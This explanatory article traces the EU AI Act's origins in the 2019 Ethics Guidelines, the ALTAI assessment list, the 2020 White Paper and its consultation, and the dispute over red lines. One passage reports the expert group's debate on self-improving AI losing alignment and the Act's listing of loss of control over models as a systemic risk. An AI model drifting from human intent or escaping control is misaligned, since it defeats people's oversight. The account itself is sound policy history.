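# Precursors of the EU AI Act: the 2019 Ethics Guidelines, the 2020 White Paper and Parliament's 2020 resolutions

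## The expert group and the dispute over red lines, 2018 to April 2019

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's binding law on artificial intelligence (AI). The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, but many of its ideas go back to documents from 2018 to 2020. In those years an expert group wrote voluntary ethics guidelines for the Commission, the Commission published a White Paper with options for a law, and the European Parliament passed resolutions on what such a law should contain.

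### How the EU makes law, and what the Act contains

Three institutions make most EU law. With few exceptions, only the Commission, the EU's executive, may propose a law. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, can then amend the proposal, which becomes law only if both accept the same text. Parliament can pass a resolution asking the Commission for a proposal, but it cannot force the Commission to make one.

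A regulation applies directly to people and companies in every member state, and authorities can fine those who break it. Guidelines are not legally binding, so a company that endorses them and then ignores them faces no penalty for doing so, though it may be breaking another law, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

The Act attaches different duties to different kinds of AI, and they take effect in stages:

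| Rules | What they cover | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Uses that the Act bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | Documentation and copyright duties for developers of models that can do many tasks; safety duties for the most capable models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency | Telling people that they are dealing with a machine; labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 for most duties |
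| High-risk AI, listed uses | Risk management, data quality and human oversight in areas such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | The same duties for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2028 |

The two high-risk dates come from amendments that the EU adopted in 2026. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

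### The 2018 strategy and the expert group

The Commission published its first AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, in April 2018. It had three aims: more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and an adequate ethical and legal framework. For the third aim the Commission wanted ethics guidelines, and in June 2018 it appointed 52 people to the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (the expert group) to write them. The group also had to write policy and investment recommendations for EU institutions and national governments. Advice on new legislation belonged in those recommendations, not in the guidelines.

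Nathalie Smuha, the lawyer who coordinated the expert group for the Commission, recalls in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that members had only six months from their first meeting to draft the guidelines and three more to revise them. Under the rules of procedure, they had to seek consensus and could vote only if that failed. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead. None did, although the first page of the guidelines included a note that members did not necessarily agree with every statement.

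The group published its draft on 18 December 2018 and received more than 500 comments over six weeks. The draft had referred to trustworthy AI "made in Europe", but some commenters persuaded the group that the framework should cover any AI used in Europe, wherever it was made. The final text, the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (the Guidelines), appeared on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's page releasing them, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), says that trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and that a system must meet seven requirements to be considered trustworthy.

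Critics objected to the group's membership. In *No red lines*, an article that the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch published in English, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Including trade associations, the number rose to 26, half the group. By comparison, they counted four experts in ethics and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. The software company SAP was in effect represented three times, by an employee, by a trade association and by the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

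The figure of ten civil society members may be too high. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, gave a different breakdown in slides on the European Parliament's website: 23 from companies, 19 academics and 10 from civil society. Those numbers already add up to 52, so the three trade associations are probably among the ten. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), which put the membership at 56, found only six civil society organisations. EUobserver also reported, based on internal documents, that the Commission had first planned for more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones.

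### Metzinger's charge

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining red lines, things that nobody in Europe should ever do with AI. They held several workshops. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by facial recognition, and covert AI (systems that conceal that they are machines).

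Most of what is known about what happened next comes from members who lost the argument. Metzinger told EUobserver that Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, instructed him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses, and that industry members had threatened to leave the group if the word stayed. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology trade association DigitalEurope, had made sure that the term "red lines" was also removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to them.

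Metzinger called this "ethics washing". In his slides he defined it as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. In April 2019 he told a conference of university leaders that one could find it "everywhere right now", Times Higher Education reported. The term was already in use, and Wagner (2018) had argued in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* that both companies and governments tend to treat ethics as an easy alternative to regulation.

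The two accusations are that industry took the hard limits out of the text and that the whole exercise served to hold off a law.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

The red lines had gone before the public saw anything. In the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), the relevant section already has the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI". Under it the members noted that they had not agreed on how far the items that followed were concerns at all. All four of Metzinger and Bergmann's subjects are there, with qualifications:

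- **Facial recognition** raised "strong concerns" where neither existing law nor the protection of core values clearly justified it.
- **Covert AI** was a matter for developers and deployers, who should make sure that people knew, or could find out, that they were dealing with a machine.
- **Citizen scoring** by public authorities endangered freedom, "especially" when it was disproportionate or had no legitimate purpose.
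- **Autonomous weapons** called for a binding international position, which Parliament had already demanded, though the group added that such weapons could also reduce collateral damage.

A comparison of the two published texts therefore cannot show who removed the term, or exactly when, but it does show that the text on scoring became weaker. Elsewhere, the draft contained one flat prohibition: "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government." The final Guidelines omit that sentence and instead allow scoring where there is a clear justification and the measures are proportionate and fair.

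The final guidelines were stronger than the draft on conflicts between principles. In the draft, the group wrote that there was "no set way" to deal with trade-offs. Commenters asked for more guidance, and the group added that certain rights are absolute and cannot be balanced, giving human dignity as the example. The final version also states that a system "should not proceed in that form" if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. The think tank cep, in its policy brief *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, likewise took the passage to mean that nobody may weigh dignity against other rights.

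Metzinger's remark to Klöver and Fanta that the document contained "no more non-negotiable ethical principles" therefore goes too far, and his own slides concede that there can be situations without an acceptable trade-off. But he was right on the point that mattered most to him, which was that the Guidelines put no named use of AI off limits. A company that builds a facial recognition system has to decide for itself whether dignity is at stake, and it has an obvious interest in finding that it is not. Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group did not adopt, quotes him making this distinction in a blog post, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Metzinger thought the legal anchoring in European values was "excellent" and the abstract principles were acceptable, but that the damage lay in the treatment of long-term risks, concrete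 applications and case studies.

### The quarrel over long-term risks

The members argued longest about the draft's subsection on "potential longer-term concerns", which again carried a note that the group disagreed about it. The subsection named artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (systems that reach moral judgments of their own and act on them), and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. The footnotes explained that conscious machines might suffer in large numbers, that moral agents would make it hard to keep responsibility with humans, and that a self-improving system might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built them in carefully. The group called these concerns speculative and very distant, but argued that a low probability of very great harm still justified some investment in research.

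The final text keeps one short paragraph that mentions long-term concerns in general terms and recommends regular assessment. The examples moved to a footnote, which records that some members took such risks seriously and that "many others consider this unrealistic". Klöver and Fanta reported that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in.

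This episode does not fit well with the claim that industry captured the group. Smuha recalls that the group debated the matter until the last hour of its last meeting, and that members often did not divide by stakeholder group on the most controversial points. EUobserver found that Google and Microsoft funded Floridi's laboratory at Oxford, but Floridi answered that he worked "with full academic freedom and without influence from funders". Neither report links the funding to his position on this question, and many academics without such funding thought in 2019 that talk of superintelligence was a distraction.

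The Act's drafters were less dismissive. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Act's preamble lists loss of control over models that do not follow human intent as one of these risks.

### The replies

On the day of publication, Bonefeld-Dahl defended the process in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), calling the Guidelines a breakthrough because such a diverse group had produced them. Industry did not get everything it asked for. According to EUobserver, other members refused when Google's representative proposed copying part of the company's own ethics guidelines into the text.

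Smuha argued that because the group adopted its text by consensus rather than by vote, "not one stakeholder group could impose its views upon others". This answers the charge that industry wrote the Guidelines. It is a much weaker answer to Metzinger's complaint, which was about something industry kept out, because a consensus rule gives a veto to any faction that is ready to walk away. The absence of dissenting opinions does not prove much either, since Metzinger signed too.

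Smuha had a better answer to the accusation of delay. She noted that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and that an expert group has no power to make law, and argued that anyone who disliked their voluntary nature should have complained to the Commission. She also pointed out that many EU laws already applied to AI and that nobody had declared a moratorium on new ones. Many commenters had also complained that the draft blurred ethics and law. Smuha thought the draft's wording already ruled out that reading, but a small legal task force still reviewed it, separated "lawful" from "ethical" in the definition of trustworthy AI, and gave more emphasis to the statement that the Guidelines were no substitute for regulation.

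Klöver and Fanta reported that the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the Guidelines in time, and that this suited DigitalEurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. The pause was short, and in its policy recommendations of 26 June 2019 the group called for the EU to explore binding rules on the "critical concerns" and to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI with a significant impact on people's lives. It also recommended a ban on citizen scoring, according to Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring and limits* (2019). Metzinger and another member, Fanny Hidvegi of the digital rights organisation Access Now, nevertheless condemned that document too, calling it "dumbed down". If the ethics debate was meant to prevent a law, it failed within months. In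 a reply to Smuha's article, Molavi (2019) still argued that the next step had to be enforceable law with effective red lines.

Metzinger's verdict on the Guidelines was more mixed than the phrase "ethics washing" suggests. In a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also "the best in the world on the subject". He wrote that neither the United States nor China had anything comparable. He thought only the next Commission could realistically draw the red lines.

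### The four red lines in the Act

**Autonomous weapons** are outside the Act altogether. It does not apply to AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

Some forms of **citizen scoring** have been illegal since 2 February 2025. Neither public bodies nor companies may use AI to rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal traits if the score leads to worse treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. Scoring remains lawful if the score is used only in its own setting and its effects are proportionate. The expert group had similarly accepted scoring in schools and for driving licences. The boundary is hard to find, and the European Commission's *Relazione feedback consultazione Commissione UE su pratiche vietate e definzione sistemi* (2025), a report on a consultation about the bans, lists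 social scoring among the practices that most concerned respondents, who wanted clearer guidelines.

The AI Act partly bans facial recognition, the result of a dispute that ran from the White Paper to the final negotiations. The police may not use AI to identify people in public places in real time by their faces or other bodily traits, except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. Most other remote identification counts as high-risk AI and is legal under conditions.

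**Covert AI** became subject to a disclosure rule. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who supplies a system that deals directly with people must design it so that those people are told they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Systems authorised by law to detect or investigate crime are exempt, unless the public uses them to report offences.

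## The Ethics Guidelines and their assessment list, April 2019 to July 2020

The Guidelines do not prohibit any specific use of AI, so their practical value depends on whether a company can use their general principles to make decisions about its own product. To help companies do this, the expert group derived ethical principles from fundamental rights, turned the principles into requirements and broke the requirements down into questions.

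### From rights to questions

The rights come from the EU treaties, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law, and include dignity, individual freedom, equality and the rule of law. The group derived four principles from them. Respect for human autonomy means that AI should not coerce, deceive or manipulate people. Prevention of harm covers physical and mental harm, and harm to the natural environment. Fairness requires a just distribution of benefits and burdens without unfair bias, and a way for people to contest decisions and obtain redress. Explicability means that people can find out what a system is for and, as far as possible, why it reached a decision that affects them. The draft of December 2018 had a fifth principle, "do good", which the group dropped.

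An engineer cannot build a fair system from a definition of fairness, so the group turned the principles into seven requirements, down from ten in the draft. The European Commission summarises them on its page about the Guidelines, roughly as follows:

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions, and someone can supervise the system |
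| Technical robustness and safety | The system withstands attacks, gives accurate and reproducible results, and has a fallback plan |
| Privacy and data governance | The organisation protects personal data, checks data quality and controls access |
| Transparency | The organisation can trace and explain results, and people know that they are dealing with AI and what its limits are |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities, and those affected have a say |
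| Societal and environmental well-being | The organisation considers the effects on society, the environment and future generations |
| Accountability | Auditors can examine the system, someone answers for its results, and people can obtain redress |

These requirements cover only two of the three parts of trustworthy AI, the ethical and the robust. Lawful AI complies with all applicable law. Ethical AI also respects ethical principles where the law has gaps or is out of date. Robust AI is reliable enough, technically and in its social setting, not to cause harm by accident. The group gave no guidance on lawful AI, so a company could conclude that it met all seven requirements and still be breaking the law. The group assumed that everyone who develops or uses AI must obey the law anyway, and stated that nothing in its text was legal advice.

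### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a retailer has developed software that scores CVs and ranks applicants, and a recruiter invites the top twenty to an interview. The law firm blog Inside Global Tech (2020) lists many of the questions the retailer would find in the final assessment list of July 2020.

On oversight, the retailer has to state whether the system is autonomous or has a human in the loop, on the loop or in command. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision. A human on the loop intervenes during design and then monitors the system, while a human in command decides whether, when and how to use it. The retailer might claim to have a human in the loop because a recruiter sends every invitation, but the recruiter never opens the application ranked 300th, so the software in effect decides the outcome for that applicant.

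The expert group recommends that organisations assess a system's effect on fundamental rights, including whether it could discriminate against anyone, before they turn to the seven requirements. A retailer assessing its hiring software, for example, later has to say whether it has a procedure to avoid unfair bias in the input data and the design of the algorithm, and whether people can flag problems. If it trained the software on its own past hiring decisions without checking whether they had favoured men, it should answer no to the question about data.

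One transparency question is whether the company explained the system's decisions "to the users". Here "users" most naturally means the recruiter, since the list elsewhere uses "subjects" for the people affected. The retailer could therefore truthfully answer yes even if rejected applicants received no explanation, which would fall short of what the group meant by explicability.

The company checks whether it has built "redress by design" into systems that can harm individuals. This might, for example, let a rejected applicant ask a person to reread the application.

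Suppose the retailer answers no on both bias and redress. According to *How to complete ALTAI*, the instructions on the website of the expert group (AI HLEG), certain answers trigger recommendations. The company also rates its own compliance with each requirement, and the website turns these ratings into a diagram. Only the company sees the results. It does not have to follow the recommendations, tell the applicants or delay the launch, and it may skip any question it considers irrelevant to its sector. Inside Global Tech noted that there was also no certificate to lose.

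Other laws may still require the retailer to act. EU equality law prohibits discrimination in hiring, whether by a manager or a program, and the GDPR gives applicants a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions. The Act's duties for high-risk AI will later apply to hiring tools as well.

### When principles conflict

The group's example of a conflict is predictive policing, the use of software to forecast crime. It may prevent harm, but the police may need surveillance that restricts people's liberty, so prevention of harm conflicts with respect for autonomy. The group asked developers to identify the interests at stake, acknowledge the trade-off openly, weigh it on evidence rather than intuition, document the decision and keep it under review. Someone must also be accountable for the choice. The group gave no formula for resolving such conflicts, so except where the absolute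 rights it added after the consultation apply, two police forces could follow this method carefully and reach opposite conclusions.

The Act has since settled part of the example by banning the use of AI to predict that a person will commit a crime when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban generally does not cover forecasts of where crime will happen.

Most conflicts between requirements are less dramatic. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, point out that audit logs improve accountability but create privacy risks. In their three-hour training sessions for engineers, ethics reviewers and students, participants first look for measures that serve several requirements. If a conflict remains, they have to justify putting one requirement first.

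### The pilot and the final list

The group considered its first assessment list unfinished. From 26 June to 1 December 2019, organisations could test it and report back through a survey, in-depth interviews or the European AI Alliance, the Commission's online forum. More than 350 took part.

Participants commented on the list's feasibility, content, structure and relation to existing rules, according to AI HLEG's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group shortened the list, removed overlaps and ambiguous adjectives, and let respondents skip questions that earlier answers had made irrelevant. It also separated legal obligations from recommendations more clearly. Companies needed this distinction because the first list came from a document that did not cover legal obligations.

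The exercise was meant to improve a voluntary checklist, but its most useful result for the Commission was a finding about the law that gave it an argument for binding rules. The European Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports that existing rules already reflected a number of the requirements, but that in many economic sectors no legislation specifically covered transparency, traceability and human oversight. In the hiring example, equality law prohibited a discriminatory ranking, but the retailer and a court might never discover one if the retailer had no records of how its software ranked people. The evidence for the finding was not strong, because it came from volunteers and the White Paper gives it in one sentence without figures.

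The final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), appeared on 17 July 2020 as a document and a prototype web tool. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, an article on AI in hospitals, counts 63 questions and warns that yes-or-no answers are not enough for a proper assessment. Designers also have to justify choosing one safeguard over another. The expert group recommends a team that includes developers, data scientists, procurement officers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will work with the system.

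ALTAI has reached a wider audience than a voluntary list normally would because Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, strongly encourages applicants whose projects involve AI to use it.

### What happens when people use ALTAI

Published tests of ALTAI tend to be case studies of a single project. The most informative about its scores is *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, 2026), which examines a product recommender that a Norwegian platform for second-hand goods had bought from a supplier. Three researchers, with expertise in human-computer interaction, machine learning and data protection, each completed the web tool independently. Two of the platform's senior employees completed it together, making four assessments in total.

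The results differed widely, even though the researchers had practised on the first requirement and compared notes beforehand. For transparency, one researcher's answers produced a score of zero, the other two researchers' about 3, and the company's about 4. Fairness scores ranged from zero to about 3. The four came closest to agreement on technical robustness, where all the scores were low.

Part of the explanation is missing information. The researchers saw no documentation on training data or bias tests, and the company could not answer some questions about a product it had bought. The tool had no "don't know" option, so the researchers had to guess. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of these gaps from that of ambiguous questions or different values. They found the discussion useful but advise against treating the scores as measurements. The company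 considered the list very thorough but called the exercise "very little useful" for evaluating its recommender, because the questions seemed to be meant for firms that develop their own algorithms.

The tool's recommendations can also be unsuitable or missing. It suggests a "stop button" to abort an operation safely, which makes little sense for product recommendations in an online shop. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* reports an assessment of a voice assistant for manufacturing that received lower scores on oversight and societal well-being, but no recommendations on either.

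ALTAI seems to work better for people who build the system themselves. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied it to a driver-assistance system under development and found that most of it applied, although they could disregard parts on human agency and transparency. They asked for fewer redundant questions and for versions adapted to different industries and stages of development.

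Developers may also pay most attention to the parts closest to their daily work. Saad, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be*, asked ten developers and data scientists on a Parkinson's disease project to rate the importance of ALTAI's topics. Accuracy and privacy were among the highest-rated topics, which averaged between 7.1 and 8.4 out of 10. Avoiding bias and human oversight averaged between 6.0 and 6.8, effects on work and skills 4.8, and effects on society or democracy 4.7. The developers considered environmental well-being unrelated to the project. Ten people on one project cannot represent clinical AI, and a survey of priorities does not test whether ALTAI improves anything. But organisations may leave out parts of ALTAI, and these ratings suggest which parts a technical team would leave out first.

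### Objections to the Guidelines and the list

In April 2019 Metzinger, the philosopher who had tried to define the red lines, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy. A machine has no intentions and cannot keep or break a promise. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity (2026)* likewise notes that the Guidelines rest on a "non-trivial assumption" that AI systems can be objects of trust. The group had partly anticipated this objection and wrote that trustworthiness also concerns the people and processes around a system. That is a reasonable reply to the conceptual objection, but in practice a label on a product can draw attention away from the company behind it, and an applicant rejected by the ranking tool would need to trust that company.

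A more practical worry is that nobody outside the company checks the answers. The company even answers the accountability question about whether independent third parties can audit the system. The group never presented ALTAI as an audit, and its website disclaims any guarantee that a system assessed with it meets the requirements. In the Norwegian case, the company gave itself the highest transparency score but low scores on robustness and fairness, so the case does not show simple self-flattery. However, because the answers are confidential, they cannot reassure outsiders.

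The questions also set no thresholds. The retailer has to say whether it has a procedure against bias, but not how large a difference between men and women in the ranking would be too large. The group argued that context matters, because software that recommends songs does not raise the same concerns as software that proposes medical treatment. This justifies setting different thresholds for different uses, but not omitting them altogether. *Trust and Transparency in AI (2025)* lists the lack of standardised metrics and the reliance on manual questionnaires among the obstacles to evaluating trustworthy AI. *E-LENS (2025)* cites a review that found too few actionable recommendations for industry.

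Without thresholds, people may tick every box and believe that they have met the requirement. Prégent and Grinbaum acknowledge this risk and respond by using their ALTAI-based checklist to prompt group debate, not as a complete inventory of problems. The European Commission had suggested a similar use in the White Paper, which proposed turning the assessment list into an indicative "curriculum" for AI developers. This is probably the best use of the list, though it means giving up the idea that a completed form can prove anything.

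### The June 2019 Recommendations

The expert group thought some kinds of AI needed more than self-assessment. On the day the pilot opened, it published its Policy and Investment Recommendations, which call for 33 actions by the EU and its member states, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy. Many concern investment, skills and research, but the chapter on regulation most resembles the later Act.

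The group proposed that rules should be stronger where harm is more likely or more serious, and that lawmakers should distinguish several classes of risk. For "unacceptable" risks, or threats of substantial harm, it recommended the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act before they have full proof of harm. It also warned against unnecessarily prescriptive rules and wanted the EU to review its existing laws for gaps first.

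The group went further on bans than it had in April. It called for a ban on citizen scoring, which ALLAI, a Dutch organisation founded by three of the group's members, puts first in its summary, *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. The group also wanted governments to refrain from disproportionate mass surveillance, and it brought back the term "red lines", which it wanted defined in dialogue with stakeholders. It left lawmakers to draft those lines and decide which uses belonged in which risk class.

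### The Guidelines in the Act

Parliament later tried to give the requirements a legal footing for all AI, not only high-risk systems. Its amendments to the Act, adopted on 14 June 2023, included a new Article 4a that would have obliged everyone covered by the law to make their "best efforts" to follow six general principles, which were the Guidelines' requirements except for accountability. But for high-risk AI, companies would have complied by meeting the Act's detailed requirements, and for other systems Parliament specified that the article created no new obligations under the Act. The article might still have guided courts and standard-setters.

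The article was dropped during negotiations with the Council. Its definitions reappear almost word for word in recital 27, which restores accountability and adds the word "non-binding". Recitals, the numbered explanations before the articles of an EU law, help courts interpret the articles but cannot themselves create duties. Under recital 7, the common rules for high-risk AI should take the Guidelines into account, and recital 165 encourages developers and deployers of all AI systems to apply elements of them voluntarily.

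Article 95 gives the Guidelines their clearest role in the Act. It requires the Commission's AI Office and the member states to facilitate voluntary codes of conduct, which may include elements of the Guidelines and can cover any AI system. The codes need clear objectives and indicators to measure whether participants achieve them, which ALTAI never had.

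## The White Paper and its public consultation, February to July 2020

The expert group had left lawmakers to decide which uses of AI needed binding rules. The Commission gave a first answer on 19 February 2020 in the White Paper, a policy paper that set out options for a law on civilian AI and invited comments. In the first part, on investment, the Commission wanted to attract more than €20 billion a year in public and private money over the next decade, and planned research centres, training and support for small companies. The second part, on regulation, caused most of the controversy.

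### Why the Commission turned to law

The White Paper was partly a response to Ursula von der Leyen's pledge, made before she took office as Commission President in December 2019, to propose legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days. It met that deadline but contained options rather than a draft law.

The White Paper argued that existing law already applied to AI but was hard to enforce when, as in the hiring example, nobody could reconstruct how a system had reached a decision. The European Commission also found gaps in product safety law, which generally did not cover services and might not cover software sold on its own. The law also concentrated on dangers present at the time of sale, although a system that learns can change afterwards. The Commission also gave the example of a child's smartwatch with poor security, which may injure nobody itself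 but could let a stranger reach the child. Safety inspectors might find it difficult to intervene in such a case.

The Commission also feared that member states would regulate AI differently. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which advised the federal government, had proposed five levels of regulation, from no special rules for the most harmless systems to a complete ban on the most dangerous. Denmark was testing a data ethics seal, and Malta had a voluntary certification scheme. These were proposals and voluntary schemes, so conflict between national laws was still only a prediction. The prediction mattered because, as cep explained in its brief on the White Paper, the EU could base an AI law on its internal market powers if differing national laws were likely to create obstacles to trade.

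Anyone could comment on the White Paper through an online survey until 14 June 2020. The European Commission published the results on 17 July. Of the 1,215 replies, 406 came from citizens and 352 from companies and business associations. Forty-two percent supported a new legal framework, 33% thought that changes to existing laws could be enough, and only 3% were content with existing law.

The respondents selected themselves, so these percentages do not measure European public opinion. People with strong views and organisations with staff to answer surveys are more likely to reply. The survey is more useful as a record of interested groups' positions. For example, even if every reply in favour of the existing law had come from business, those replies would make up only about one in ten of the business total. Few companies that answered defended the status quo, so the main disagreement was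 over how far new rules should reach.

### The two-part test for high-risk AI

The Commission wanted to avoid burdening every company that used AI, especially small ones. It therefore proposed mandatory requirements only for high-risk AI, which it would identify with two questions:

1. **Is the sector risky?** The law would contain a complete list of sectors where significant risks were likely, which the EU would review periodically. The Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as border control, the courts and social security.
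2. **Is this particular use risky?** A use might qualify if it could cause injury, death or significant damage, if it had legal or similarly serious effects on someone's rights, or if people could not reasonably avoid its effects.

A system was high-risk only if the answer to both questions was yes. The Commission made an exception for some uses, which would always be high-risk whatever the sector: recruitment, uses that affect workers' rights, and remote biometric identification and other intrusive surveillance. It also left open whether to add uses that affect consumer rights.

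The test gives the following results for four systems, with the position under the Act alongside:

| System | White Paper | The Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital appointment scheduling | Not high-risk: a listed sector, but normally no serious danger | Not high-risk in itself |
| Diagnostic tool | High-risk: healthcare, and a wrong result can injure a patient | High-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside check before sale |
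| Software that ranks job applicants | High-risk through the recruitment exception | High-risk as a listed use |
| Credit scoring of individuals | Unclear: serious effects, but finance was not among the sectors named | High-risk as a listed use, except for detecting fraud |

The Act has no separate sector test. The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two routes to high-risk status. The first covers AI that is a product under certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, where the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The diagnostic tool takes this route. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring. The law firm William Fry reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat scoring for consumer loans and mortgages as high-risk, whether the lender or an outside supplier provides the model.

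The Act still relies partly on sectors. Annex III groups the uses it lists under eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement, and the Commission can add new uses only within those areas. To add a ninth area, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act.

The Act also keeps the White Paper's second question, but it presumes that a use on the list is high-risk unless the developer shows otherwise, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses their personal data to evaluate them. The retailer's software does this when it ranks CVs, so it is always high-risk.

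In 2026 the EU narrowed the product route. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), AI that serves only convenience, performance or similar purposes does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The same amendments moved most of the rules for AI in machinery into the EU's machinery law.

### Too crude, or not precise enough

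The Commission's own example of a harmless use in a risky sector was a hospital appointment system. The Scottish Government's reply to the consultation, *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, pointed out that a system that gave a patient the wrong priority could delay life-saving treatment. The Act does not fully address this objection. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines exclude tools for managing medical appointments but include systems that prioritise patients in an emergency department. Software that orders a waiting list for cancer surgery may fit neither description, though it could still be included through the product route if it counts as a medical device.

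Such distinctions can be very fine. In another of its draft examples, the European Commission treats a system that invites people to cancer screening as high-risk if it also evaluates whether they are eligible. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care is not high-risk.

Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna who also belonged to the expert group, objected to the sector test itself. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background two months after the White Paper, they argued that ethical problems arise in every sector and that applications move from one use to another. They called the division into high and low risk a possible "Trojan horse" for harmful products not clearly flagged as high-risk. The Scottish Government described how a developer could have a product assessed for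 a low-risk sector and later repurpose it with a software update. The Act now covers part of this problem, since a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the developer's duties.

The two philosophers also suspected that the Commission wanted to be tough on public sectors such as health while leaving private companies alone. The recruitment exception counts against this, because it would have applied to private employers in every sector. But they had some reason to be suspicious, because neither finance nor social media appeared among the Commission's examples of risky sectors.

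Michael Kratsios, then the US government's chief technology officer, also criticized the two categories, saying that the Commission "clumsily attempts to bucket" AI as high-risk or not, according to the law firm CMS's *High-risk AI*. He preferred a spectrum. The Scottish Government did too, but for a different purpose. It considered the proposed requirements good design for any AI system and wanted the level of risk to determine how strictly they applied.

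cep, which generally favours free markets, supported the Commission's approach. It warned that strict rules for all AI would put European start-ups at a disadvantage, because American competitors could grow at home before they had to comply with EU law. Its complaint was that "high-risk" was too vague. Almost any decision can have a legal effect, so cep wanted the law to specify when an effect was significant. It also asked who would decide whether a system was high-risk. GovAI's *Consultation on the European Commission’s White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, the response of a research centre on AI governance, supported measures to build trust but asked for proportionate and flexible rules.

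In the survey, 42.5% agreed that new compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk AI, and 30.6% doubted it. Among business respondents, 54.6% agreed. Science|Business (2020) reported this as a slim majority of companies in favour of new legislation for high-risk AI, but the question was about whether to limit any new requirements to high-risk AI. A company that wanted as little regulation as possible could also have answered yes.

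The Commission could also cite 59% support for its definition of high-risk AI, but only 449 respondents answered that question. About 265 people therefore supported the definition, just over a fifth of everyone who took part. Those who did not answer may have had no opinion or found the question too technical, so they should not be counted as opponents.

A spectrum describes risk more accurately than two categories, but a company needs to know before it builds a product whether the law requires an assessment. The Scottish Government acknowledged that its approach might need a dialogue between developer and regulator, which would take both of them time and be hardest on small firms. The Act keeps a firm boundary around high-risk AI, but it also bans riskier uses and sets transparency duties for certain other systems, which brings it closer to the German proposal than to the White Paper. On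 cep's question, the Act lets the developer decide first, but a developer who claims an exception for a listed use must document the reasons and register the system.

### The proposed requirements and what became law

The requirements came largely from the Guidelines. Developers would have to train high-risk systems on data broad enough to cover dangerous situations and representative enough to avoid unlawful discrimination. They would have to keep records of how they selected the data and built the system, and in some cases keep the data itself. They would also have to tell deployers what the system was for, how accurate it was likely to be and under what conditions it worked. The system would have to handle errors, produce reproducible results and resist attempts to manipulate it.

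The Commission described several forms of human oversight that could suit different risks. Only a person might be allowed to reject an application for social security, while software might reject a credit card application if a person could review the decision afterwards. Someone in a driverless car might be able to press a stop button, or the designers might make the car stop by itself when poor visibility affected its sensors.

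| Guidelines | White Paper | The Act's main rules for high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight | Article 14 |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness and accuracy | Articles 9 and 15 |
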